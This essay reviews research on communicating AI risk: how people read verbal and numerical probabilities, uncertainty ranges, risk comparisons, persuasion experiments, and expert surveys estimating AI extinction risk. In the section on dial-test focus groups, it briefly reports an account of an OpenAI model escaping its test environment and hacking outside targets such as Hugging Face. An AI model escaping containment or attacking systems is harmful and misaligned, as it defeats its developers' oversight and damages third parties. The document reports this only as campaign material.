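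These effects depend partly on numeracy, the ability to work with numbers. In a 2006 study, Ellen Peters and colleagues told people about a psychiatric patient who might become violent. Less numerate people rated the danger higher when they read that 10 out of every 100 similar patients commit an act of violence than when they read that 10% do. Highly numerate people gave about the same rating either way. Counts may therefore help readers calculate a risk but also make it feel larger, particularly for the less numerate readers who most need the help. Giving the count and the percentage together seems a sensible precaution, though none of these experiments tested it on AI risks.

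### Words and numbers

Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American military chiefs thought it had about a 30% chance of success. Their report to President Kennedy gave it "a fair chance". The general who wrote the phrase expected readers to take it to mean "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favourable. Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use this story as an example of what can happen when an adviser has a number and does not report it.

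The best evidence on such phrases comes from climate science. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, uses a fixed vocabulary in which "very likely" means a probability above 90% and "virtually certain" means above 99%. The psychologist David Budescu and colleagues tested it on more than 10,000 people in 24 countries. According to a news report by Verma, Howgego and Padma, the researchers randomly assigned people to two groups. One group read sentences with the IPCC's phrases, and the other read the same sentences with the number in brackets, as in "very likely (more than 90 per cent)". Everyone then estimated the highest and lowest probability the author could have meant.

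FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that only 27% of participants interpreted the IPCC's probability phrases as intended when the phrases appeared without numbers, compared with 40% when numbers were included. People who misread a phrase tended to place it too close to 50%, so they took high probabilities to be lower than the IPCC meant and low probabilities to be higher. In his 2016 account for the IPCC, Budescu noted that even the group without bracketed numbers had the IPCC's table of definitions. An earlier experiment by Budescu's team also found that people who could consult such a table whenever they liked understood the phrases less well than people who saw the number in the sentence.

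If this carries over to AI, many people will imagine a much higher chance than intended when a scientist calls an AI catastrophe "very unlikely", meaning a chance of 2%. A scientist who calls it "very likely" will alarm them less than intended. Adding the number, as in "very unlikely (about 2%)", should reduce both errors but won't eliminate them, because 60% of the people who saw the IPCC's numbers still gave a different range. FERN reports that one of the researchers attributed this to people's opinions influencing how they interpreted what they read. Political views about AI could have a similar effect, but an earlier American study by Budescu's group found that adding the number helped people regardless of their ideology or environmental views.

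The wording of a low probability can also affect how much people think scientists agree. The IPCC recommends negative terms such as "unlikely" for low probabilities. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) compared these with positive terms such as "a small probability" in eight preregistered experiments with 4,150 participants. People who read the negative terms thought that scientists agreed less about the outcome. This matters for AI because low probabilities of very bad outcomes are common in the field. "Extinction is unlikely" and "there is a small probability of extinction" could both express 5%, but the first may sound as though experts doubt the whole idea.

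An organisation that insists on using words rather than numbers can still choose words that readers understand better. In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2015) measured what people understand by various probability terms and built vocabularies from the results. Readers understood these vocabularies better than the official ones of the IPCC, the US National Intelligence Council and British Defence Intelligence.

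### Admitting uncertainty

Scientists and journalists often worry that the public will stop trusting them if they admit that a number is uncertain. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments that tested this, with 5,780 participants. One experiment repeated earlier ones on a national sample, and another took place on the BBC News website. People read a fact about a topic such as immigration or global warming. Some saw only the number, some also saw a numerical range, and others were told in words that the number was uncertain.

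People noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only a little, and mostly when the caveat was verbal. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, concludes in its *Paper Summary* that numerical uncertainty makes people less confident in the number, "as it should", without reducing their trust in the source. That conclusion is fair for ranges, but not for verbal caveats.

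In *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics on public trust*, Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2021) repeated the test during the Covid-19 pandemic. In their main experiment, with 10,519 people in several countries, a numerical range slightly lowered trust in the statistic and had no effect on trust in its source. Vague statements that the figure was uncertain could slightly lower both. One plausible reason is that a range such as "between 8% and 12%" shows that somebody has measured the uncertainty, while a reader told only that "this figure is uncertain" can imagine that the number could be anything.

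The experiments used facts such as unemployment figures and case counts, where the range reflects a limit of measurement and is usually narrow. A failure rate from a few hundred AI test runs is similar. An expert's range for the probability of human extinction expresses uncertainty about the expert's own degree of belief, and it can be so wide that readers may reasonably ask what the expert knows. No one has shown that readers keep their trust when given a range like that, so the experiments don't establish that experts should say "between 1% and 20%" instead of "nobody really knows, but perhaps 10%".

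A range is also different from a statement of confidence. *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) distinguishes the probability that a judgement is true from the analyst's confidence in reaching it. Lohn's proposal to report ignorance separately from probability relies on the same distinction.

### How much rounding costs

Intelligence agencies have long treated numerical probabilities as false precision. The US Defense Intelligence Agency told its analysts in 2015 not to use percentages for likelihood, and the National Intelligence Council explained in 2007 that exact numbers would "imply more rigor than we intend". If the extra detail in numbers is only noise, removing it shouldn't make forecasts less accurate.

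Friedman, Baker and colleagues tested this with 888,328 forecasts from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting tournament that ran from 2011 to 2015 with funding from an American intelligence research agency. The 1,832 forecasters answered 380 questions, such as whether North Korea would detonate a nuclear bomb before a certain date. The researchers rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the verbal category it would fall into, and compared its accuracy before and after rounding.

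The researchers measured accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 95% to many events, 95% of which happen, gets an average score of 0.95 × 0.05² + 0.05 × 0.95², or 0.0475. If she may only say "high confidence", meaning anything from 67% to 100%, a reader has to treat each forecast as 83.3%. Her score then rises 29%, to about 0.061, although she knows as much as before.

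The table shows how much the error grew on the median question.

| Forecasters | Seven official terms | Three confidence levels | Two categories (likely or not) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.9% | 7.3% | 22.1% |
| Untrained people working alone | 0.6% | 3.6% | 9.9% |
| Trained people working in teams | 0.9% | 11.0% | 30.1% |
| Superforecasters | 1.7% | 54.7% | 141.7% |

Superforecasters here are the top 2% of participants each year. Their forecasts lost the most accuracy because they were the most accurate to begin with, so a rule against numbers does the greatest damage to the best forecasts. Using the seven official terms reduced accuracy very little for anyone, but that calculation assumes that every reader interprets the terms correctly, and the IPCC experiment shows that most readers don't.

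For low probabilities, which matter most for AI catastrophes, the effect of rounding depended on the forecaster. With seven equal categories, the lowest covers everything from 0% to 14%, so the researchers rounded all those forecasts to about 7%. On the median question, this made superforecasters 32% less accurate but forecasters as a whole 0.5% more accurate. Apparently, many people who answered 1% or 2% would have been just as accurate if they had said 7%.

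Numeracy, education and scores on a reasoning test predicted almost nothing about which forecasters benefited from precision once the researchers controlled for overall accuracy. Forecasters who had an hour of training in probability, worked in a team or answered more questions tended to benefit more. Even so, the average superforecaster could usefully distinguish only about 11 levels of probability, or steps of roughly nine percentage points if the levels are equal.

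These results weaken the general objection that numbers are falsely precise. An analyst who says "70%" instead of "likely" usually gives real information, even about world politics. But the forecasters made their predictions on average 76 days before a question closed, and they could learn from the answers. The results apply most readily to questions such as whether an AI model will pass a certain test by the end of the year. They don't show whether anyone can distinguish a 5% chance of extinction from a 10% chance.

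Numbers still have an advantage for describing extinction risk. In Hickman's example, one person puts the risk at one in a million and another at 10%, but on the seven-category scale both would have to call it "remote".

### How officials act on numbers

An informative number could still do harm if it made a guess look like a measurement. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, mostly senior American officers, and on 3,017 people recruited online. In the first of two experiments, people read about fictional decisions, including a raid to free hostages in Syria, a drone strike and aid to local forces. Half saw probabilities expressed in phrases such as "likely" and half saw percentages. They then rated on seven-point scales how strongly they supported the action and how strongly they preferred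 to wait for more information.

Seeing numbers did not make people readier to act, as it should have if numbers create an illusion of rigour. Online participants who saw numbers supported the actions 0.45 points less than those who saw words. In the main group of officials the difference was 0.10 points, which could easily be chance. A second group of 199 officials read only the hostage scenario. Their average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers, and their wish to wait was almost a full point higher with numbers.

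Friedman and colleagues leave open why numbers made people more cautious. Part of the reason may be that the two versions didn't convey the same risks. In the hostage scenario, the numerical version gave a 35% chance that the raid would hurt or kill civilians, while the verbal version described this as "unlikely". According to an older review that the researchers use elsewhere in the paper, people take "unlikely" to mean about 16%, and "likely" to mean a little more than the 65% chance the scenario gave of finding the hostages. People who read the words may therefore have pictured a safer mission. If so, the experiment is better evidence that words can understate a risk than that numbers make people cautious.

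Both versions also warned that the analysts' judgements were subjective and based on incomplete information. A headline that gives a 10% chance of human extinction usually has no such warning, so the experiment can't rule out that a bare number misleads. It does suggest that adding a sentence saying the figure is someone's judgement could help. What caution would mean for AI is also unclear, because one listener may see building the technology as the risky action, while another may see restricting it that way.

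The second experiment tested the people who produce the numbers. Participants judged the chances that 30 factual statements were true, such as whether Russia's economy grew in 2014, and made five forecasts. Half answered in percentages and half chose from seven phrases. Those who used percentages had worse Brier scores, by 14% among the officials and 11% among the online participants. The officials' numerical answers were on average 26 percentage points from 50%, compared with 19 for their verbal answers. Using numbers seems to have led them to express more certainty. The gap in Brier scores came mainly from the least accurate participants, and the more accurate half showed no clear difference between formats. As in the forecasting tournament, numeracy didn't explain the result.

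Numbers may not be the main reason people are overconfident. Friedman (2025), in *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, analysed 63,130 judgements by 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 countries allied or partnered with NATO. The officials were badly overconfident. Statements they gave a 90% chance were true only 58% of the time, and 96% of the officials would have scored better if they had made every judgement with less certainty. The bias was similar whether they answered in words or in numbers, and two minutes of training reduced it significantly.

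An adviser who avoids percentages can therefore still be overconfident, and it can be harder to detect. Many AI experts are probably no better calibrated than these officials on questions outside their daily work, so a confident 90% from one of them deserves less trust than the number suggests, unless the expert has a record to support it. How much less is unknown, because the officials were giving quick survey answers, mostly about facts that someone could look up, and a considered estimate of a distant catastrophe might be better or worse calibrated.

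### Conditions under which each format helped

The formats helped with different problems, and most worked only under conditions that a probability of extinction can't meet. The main exception is putting a number beside a word such as "unlikely", because the number only has to show what the speaker believes.

| Format | Where it helped | AI statements it suits best |
|---|---|---|
| Natural frequencies | All the counts came from one group, and people used them without converting back to percentages | How many of a detector's flags are right |
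| Absolute risks over a common denominator | People had to compare two risks or judge the size of a benefit | Failure rates of two versions of a system |
| A number beside the word | The number stood in the same sentence, not in a separate table | Any expert judgement, including one about extinction |
| A numerical range | The range described uncertainty about a measured fact | A failure rate estimated from a sample of tests |
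| A finely graded probability | Forecasters had training or practice, and the questions resolved within months | Forecasts of test results or company decisions in the next year |

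## Experiments on risk comparisons and AI risk messages

Most people know how long three feet is, but few have a similar feel for a lifetime risk of 0.047. Comparing the number with something they already know helps them judge its size, but it can also imply that the risk is acceptable. If a plant manager tells a public meeting that his factory's emissions are less dangerous than the drive to the meeting, he may mean only to show how small the risk is, but his audience may hear that people who drive have no right to complain.

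Covello, Sandman and Slovic (1988) gave this example in *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons*, a manual for managers of American chemical plants. They called the implied argument false, because accepting one risk doesn't oblige anyone to accept a smaller one.

### A ranking and its test

The manual's chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts comparisons into five ranks, from those a sceptical audience will probably find relevant to those it will probably resent. The AI examples in this table are invented.

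| Rank | Kinds of comparison | An AI example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The same risk at two times; a risk and an official standard; different estimates of one risk | "The new model fails this test half as often as the old one." |
| 2 | Acting and not acting; alternative solutions; the same risk in other places | "The failure rate is 1% with the filter and 4% without it." |
| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source of a harm and all its sources | "Chatbots account for 2% of online fraud." |
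| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; other causes of the same harm | "The model that could help hackers also finds flaws for defenders." |
| 5 | Unrelated risks | "AI is less likely to kill you than your car is." |

The manual ranks comparisons by trust rather than clarity. One first-rank example is that a risk is 40% lower than before the plant installed new equipment. This is a relative risk, so a listener can't tell from it whether the danger was ever large. A third-rank example, that emissions would raise a town's yearly cancer cases from 500 to 500.15, is much more informative.

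Covello and colleagues based their ranking of risk comparisons on experience. Roth, Morgan and colleagues tested it in *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990) by asking four groups of people to judge 14 statements from the manual. The results did not match the ranking well. People rated the comparison of unrelated risks relatively favourably, although the manual ranked it last. Introducing Covello and colleagues' chapter online in 2001, Sandman admitted that later research had not supported all its "seat-of-the-pants conclusions", but he stood by the warning about the worst comparisons, especially for audiences that are already outraged.

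*What Should We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990), which shares two authors with the manual, had made a similar defence. The participants had imagined advising a manager before a calm meeting, and an angry community might react differently. The statement they liked also said its only purpose was to put the risk in context. Many real comparisons have no such disclaimer and are used to argue that a risk is acceptable.

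Slovic and colleagues supported this with a mock trial. They told 117 people that a company had supplied asbestos insulation to a school, and that three years there gave a pupil an added lifetime risk of death of 0.23 in a million. One group judged the case on that figure alone. Another also saw a table listing the risk from peanut butter as 11 in a million and the risk from smoking a pack a day for 20 years as 88,000 in a million, along with a defence expert's testimony that he would happily send his own family to the school. The rest saw all of this and then read an opposing expert's criticism.

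| Information | Participants | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| Figure, table and defence expert | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The same, plus the opposing expert | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

The comparison worked until somebody challenged it, though the groups were small and the defence expert's reassurance may explain part of the effect. The first group's responses help to separate the effect of the comparison from that of the reassurance. When its members saw the table after giving their verdicts, 21 of the 30 lowered their risk rating, but only two changed from guilty to not guilty. Most of them seem to have accepted that the risk was smaller than they had thought, but not that the company was entitled to impose it.

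### Dread, familiarity and consent

In a country of 100 million, a hazard that kills about 100 people every year has the same expected death toll as one with a one-in-a-million chance each year of killing everyone. Each resident's annual chance of dying is also the same, one in a million, yet hardly anyone would regard the two hazards as equivalent.

Slovic and other psychologists studied how people judge risks by asking them to rate hazards on scales, and *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) applies this approach to AI. The chemical manual draws on this research to list what people care about besides the size of a risk: whether it could cause a catastrophe, how much dread it inspires, whether they chose it, whether it is new, how familiar it is and whether they can control it. Driving is familiar, voluntary and partly under the driver's control,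 unlike the risk of an AI system escaping its developers.

Only part of this is an error that better numbers would correct. Someone who thinks a hazard is more likely because it is horrifying has made a factual mistake. Someone who thinks a technology is safer because it is useful has often made one too, and *Perception Gaps* reports this pattern across several technologies. Such mistakes can lead to deaths. Technical studies had generally found that asbestos endangered schoolchildren far less than the workers sent to remove it, so removing it because parents dreaded it could increase the total harm.

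But a person can know that two hazards have the same expected deaths and still object more to the one that somebody else imposes on her, or to the one that would leave no survivors. More death counts wouldn't show that she is wrong, because she is also giving weight to consent and to the survival of a community. If her judgement doesn't change once she knows the figures, the disagreement is about values, and another comparison won't address her objection.

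### AI beside pandemics, aeroplanes and cigarettes

The signatories of the 2023 statement on AI risk wanted reducing the risk of extinction from AI to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war, but they gave no probability for any of the three. The three risks are most alike in that most people have no say in whether they happen. They differ in severity, since past pandemics killed millions but left most people alive. They differ even more in evidence, since historians can count past pandemics and the world has seen what nuclear weapons did to two cities. The signatories did not claim that the danger from AI is as well established as the other two, though readers may infer it.

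*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) adds that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy, so a ban on AI would cost much more. But the review also found that many writers use the analogy for purposes that don't depend on the two being similar, so listing differences won't always refute their arguments.

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites polls in which 70% of American voters agreed with the statement in 2023, as did about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. The polls used the full statement, so they can't show whether mentioning pandemics and nuclear war changed anyone's answer.

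In the usual aeroplane comparison, you decide whether to board a plane with a 10% chance of crashing. Axios has a more careful version, in which Boeing's head of safety warns passengers that the next generation of aircraft has a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe and that Boeing doesn't know how to make it safe. This is closer to what Hubinger meant, because his fear was mainly about future systems. It also changes the decision from whether you should board to whether Boeing should build the aircraft.

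The probabilities match only because the speaker chose them to, and the comparison can make Hubinger's credence sound like a measured failure rate. It also understates the problem, because a plane crash kills hundreds of people rather than everyone, and a nervous passenger can stay at home. Finally, the comparison leaves out the benefits of taking the risk, though someone fleeing a fire might reasonably take a plane that a holidaymaker would refuse.

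The aeroplane comparison does show that the exact figure matters little to some decisions. A passenger who refuses to fly at a 10% risk would also refuse at 1%, and almost certainly at 0.1%, so someone who thinks the risk from AI is 1% can't dismiss the comparison by disputing the 10%. Aviation's own standard for catastrophic failures is about one in a billion per hour of flight, though *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) points out that some new uses of AI have no accident record from which to derive such a limit. The comparison gives someone who already thinks the risk from AI is one in a billion no reason to raise their estimate, and they can reasonably dismiss it by disputing the 10%.

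Comparisons with everyday fatal risks can make the same number sound alarming or trivial. By the estimates in the mock trial, smoking a pack a day for 20 years kills 8.8% of smokers, so a 10% chance of extinction would put each of us in slightly more danger than that. But smokers chose to start, die one at a time and leave other people behind. Their figure also comes from observed deaths, unlike an estimate of extinction risk. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at ten in a million could truthfully say that AI is less likely to kill you than peanut butter, at 11 in a million. That comparison leaves out the reason people worry about extinction, which is that everyone would die at once.

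### What AI messages change

No randomised study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have varied only the number, or only the comparison, in a message about catastrophic AI risk. Such an experiment would be easy to run. Some participants would read that a researcher puts the risk at 10%, others that he puts it at 1%, and half of each group would also read the aeroplane comparison. The experimenters could then ask participants what event the researcher meant, where his number came from and what would follow from it. Existing studies mostly measure whether people became more worried.

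In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) came fairly close to testing a risk comparison. They randomly assigned Americans to read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about AI that either did or didn't describe it in human terms. The wording made little or no difference to their views. Another 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic dangers, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons, and their views shifted substantially. They read all the excerpts together, so the study can't isolate the effect of the nuclear comparison. The shift does show that a single reading session can change opinions, which makes the null result for human-like wording more credible.

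An informal 2024 poll by AI Impacts, *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that…*, gives a reason to be careful with such changes. AI Impacts asked about 570 Americans for their p(doom) before and after they saw an argument that AI is dangerous. In the main round, the average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. One of the eleven arguments was a decoy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. It did little to raise people's estimates, but they rated it the third most compelling.

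The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates. A commenter noted that it mentioned an expert figure of around 5%, while the participants' own average was 24%, so many may have taken it as good news. If so, the same number can alarm or reassure people depending on their initial estimate. People also gave substantially lower probabilities when they chose from buttons, which included "under 1%", than when they used a slider or typed a number.

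#### The Harvard event

Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience of a public event at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions. The audience's median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent disempowerment rose from 50% to 70%.

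The 20-point rise in the median makes the change look larger than it was. People chose from seven ranges, and Kestin and Soares used the midpoint of each range. The median moved from the 40–60% range to the next one up, which counts as 20 points even if people near the boundary changed their estimates only slightly. The mean, calculated from the same midpoints, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 89 people whose answers could be matched, 54 stayed in the same range, 29 moved up and six moved down.

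Those 89 were about half of the roughly 180 people who had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Before the talk, their median was already ten times the 5% that AI researchers had given in the AI Impacts survey from which Kestin and Soares adapted the question. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Kestin and Soares told the Harvard audience to assume that AI companies proceed "largely unimpeded by external intervention", which makes the answer a conditional probability. Someone who gives 70% on that assumption, but thinks there is an even chance that governments step in and cut the risk to 10%, puts the overall risk at 40%.

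There was no control group either. A similar audience might have changed its answers just as much after reading the question twice, or in the opposite direction after listening to a persuasive sceptic for an hour. Kestin and Soares acknowledge that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, though the survey was anonymous.

Even a perfectly controlled experiment would show only that the event caused the change. The true probability is unknown, so nobody can say whether 70% is more accurate than 50%. Greater confidence doesn't show that an estimate is more accurate either. People with little previous knowledge became more confident by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, and Kestin and Soares take the link between higher confidence and changed estimates as a sign of genuine belief updating. But people can also become confident because they heard one side argued well. Among the ten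 self-described experts, nobody's estimate rose and two fell. Ten people are too few to establish anything, but if further events found the same pattern, it would suggest that the newcomers changed their estimates partly because they didn't know the counterarguments.

Listeners would show improved judgement more convincingly if they could state the strongest objection to Soares's case, distinguish a relevant argument from the one about music, or make more accurate forecasts about AI over the following year.

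#### Worry about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the common criticism that extinction warnings distract people from harm that AI is already doing. Their paper, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, reports three preregistered experiments on 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about existential danger, others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read none.

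The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or lost jobs, which people still considered more likely than a catastrophe. In one experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though this difference was borderline significant after correction for multiple tests. The next experiment, which had more participants, found no drop.

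This is good evidence against the claim that readers have a fixed supply of worry and that extinction uses it up. But an experiment in which people read five headlines once can't test critics' concern that legislators or research funders, who have limited time and money, will neglect present harms.

#### Persuasion without numbers

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues work mainly for organisations that want to mobilise the public on AI. In October 2025 they showed 1,063 Americans sets of four messages and asked which would make them most and least likely to do something such as sign a petition. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), they report that messages about jobs and children did best and messages about existential risk did worst. Because people had to choose between messages, the scores show only which ones were more compelling, and the messages about existential risk may still have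 moved them.

Trippenbach and colleagues also recommend stories of real harm, such as suicides linked to chatbots, "regardless of how common they may be". They explain that people judge how common an event is by how easily they can think of an example, so these stories can make the harm seem more common than it is. A campaign message can therefore succeed by making people's estimates of the risk less accurate.

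*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the polling firm Engagious, describes a similar result in focus groups with conservatives and liberals. In July, Engagious tested a script with warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who all run AI companies. The warnings convinced many liberals but not conservatives. In August, it replaced them with an account of how an OpenAI model had escaped its test environment and hacked outside targets, including the AI platform Hugging Face. Participants stopped treating catastrophic risk as far-fetched, and many were horrified. The size of the effect is uncertain because Engagious also changed other parts of the script and didn't randomly assign people to the versions. Participants had some reason to change their minds, since the incident showed that an AI system can break out of a test and attack real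 targets. But one incident doesn't show how often that happens or how likely such an escape is to end in catastrophe.

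## Surveys that ask experts for a probability

AI Impacts is best known for asking AI researchers when machines will outperform people and how bad the outcome might be. Katja Grace, who leads the group, has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI four times. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in December 2024. Journalists who write that "AI researchers" see a 5% or 10% chance of extinction are often quoting one of these surveys. Because the figures come from asking people for probabilities, they depend on the question, who answers it and how the survey team combines the answers.

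### The questions of 2023

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) report the 2023 wave of their survey in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They wrote to everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. They offered $50 for taking part, and 15% did. Each person answered one of three randomly assigned versions of a question about extinction.

Nearly everyone also answered a fourth question. They had to assume that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than people ("high-level machine intelligence" in the survey), then divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)".

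| Question | What it asked about | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Loss of control | Human inability to control advanced AI causes the same outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| 100 years | The general question, limited to the next 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| Outcomes | An "extremely bad" long-run outcome, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% |

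Between 41.2% and 51.4% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance on the three extinction questions, and 37.8% did on the outcomes question. News reports often quote the range 37.8% to 51.4% as though it came from one question.

Some of these answers are inconsistent. Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could destroy or disempower humanity, so it can't be more likely than the general outcome. Yet the loss-of-control question got the higher median and the higher mean, as it had in 2022. Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers, but the groups were random and the gap between the 2023 means is unlikely to be due to chance. Perhaps naming a cause made the disaster easier to imagine and therefore seem more likely.

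The mean answer to the outcomes question was surprisingly low, at little more than half the mean for the general question. An "extremely bad" outcome should include extinction, and assuming that the machines exist should, if anything, make such an outcome more likely. People probably assign less to the worst outcome when they have to divide 100% among five.

Grace treats the similar medians as a sign that the result is robust. That is fair for the claim that the typical respondent gives at least 5%, but less so for anything that depends on the difference between 9% and 19%.

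### One question, several true headlines

Even a single question can produce very different figures. Suppose ten researchers answer 0%, 1%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 50% and 70%. The median is 5% and the mean is 16.4%, close to the real results for the general question. The two highest answers make up nearly three-quarters of the sum. If the 70% answer were 20% instead, the mean would fall to 11.4% and the median would stay at 5%.

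A journalist could therefore have written any of these headlines about the general question in 2023:

- "Typical AI researcher sees 5% risk of human extinction or disempowerment"
- "AI researchers put risk of human extinction or disempowerment at 16% on average"
- "Two in five AI researchers see at least a 10% risk of human extinction or disempowerment"

All three are true, but someone who read only the second would think the profession three times as worried as someone who read only the first would. The median better describes a typical respondent. The mean makes sense for someone who thinks each respondent is equally likely to be right and needs one probability for a calculation. Neither shows how widely the respondents disagree. The standard deviation was 23 percentage points, which is larger than the mean.

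According to the Washington Examiner's *AI 'superintelligence' would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim*, Grace has said that the widespread belief in a more than tiny risk is much more telling than the exact percentage. The headline includes the percentage but omits disempowerment.

### Did the risk double?

AI Impacts collected its latest answers in December 2024 and published them in September 2026. The Hungarian financial news site Portfolio gives a detailed account in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got a 10% response rate. After it removed people invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents remained. On the general question, the median was now 10% and the mean 18.3%. Across all three extinction questions, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

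Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports the quartiles of this wave as 1%, 10% and 25%. The upper two match Portfolio's shares. The 1% is plausible because the middle half of answers to the general question in 2023 spanned 19 percentage points, which would fit a range from 1% to 20%. Hanania presents these quartiles alongside a 2022 chart of probabilities of extinction by 2100, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the AI Impacts figures include disempowerment and the general question has no deadline.

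Reporting that the median AI researcher's estimate doubled in a year would be accurate but misleading. People tend to answer in round numbers, so the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the respondents say 10% or more. The published results imply that between 44% and 48% of respondents to the three extinction questions gave answers that high in 2023, so the median doubled because that share rose by 3 to 7 percentage points. The mean across the three questions rose from 16.6% to 18.2%, a change small enough that it may be partly chance.

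A median can also stay the same while opinions change. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reported a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, the same as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) had found in the first wave. The median was 5% again in 2023, but the mean had fallen from 14% to 9% since 2022, and the share of respondents giving at least 10% had fallen from 48% to 38%. Comparisons between waves are more informative when they include the mean and that share as well as the median, but the question has to be the same in both years.

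### Asking for a year or for a probability

AI Impacts' experiments with questions about dates show how much wording can affect the answers. In 2023, half of the respondents estimated how many years it would be until high-level machine intelligence had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half estimated the chance that it would be feasible within 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

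The two methods should give about the same date, but people who named years put a 50% chance 17 years away, and people who named probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which method is more accurate, so they weighted them equally and reported a combined date of 2047. The survey's headline result was that this date was 13 years earlier than in 2022, which is less than the 17-year gap between the methods. The change since 2022 was still real, because both surveys used the same mixture of methods, and even the people who named probabilities in 2023 gave an earlier date than the combined forecast of 2022.

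In a second experiment, some respondents estimated when machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than people, and others estimated the same for every *occupation*. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the dates should be close. The 50% dates were 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. VentureBeat based a headline on the date for tasks, giving AI an even chance of beating humans at all of them in 20 years. Based on the date for occupations, the headline could have said that full automation was more than 90 years away. In the latest wave, the dates were 2042 and 2098, so the gap had narrowed from 69 years to 56.

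Grace and colleagues can't fully explain why the answers about tasks and occupations differ. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job that might be among the last to be automated, which may have reminded them of obstacles. Some may also have estimated when employers would adopt machines, although the question was only whether machines could do the work.

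Researchers have given dates 69 years apart for nearly the same event in their own field, so their answers about extinction could easily be as sensitive to how the question is asked. One experiment suggests that ordinary people's answers are far more sensitive. Ezra Karger and colleagues found in 2023 that college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI nearly a million times lower when they were first shown examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and asked to answer in the form "1 in X".

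In October 2025 Grace replied to this and other criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. She argued that someone who believes the risk is one in a million and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, and that it is hard to see why they would type 5. She added that, to her knowledge, the effect has appeared only once, and that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give slightly higher numbers than the rest. Her reply is a good answer for people who already had a tiny probability in mind, but a weaker one for people who had none until the survey asked, and who might have answered 5% on one form and 1 in 10,000 on another.

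### Who answers, and how much they have thought

The most familiar objection to these surveys is their low response rate. If worried researchers are more likely to take part, the results will exaggerate how worried the profession is. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 questions and declined to answer them. He said in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that many of the questions took the perspective of people who already believe in existential risk.

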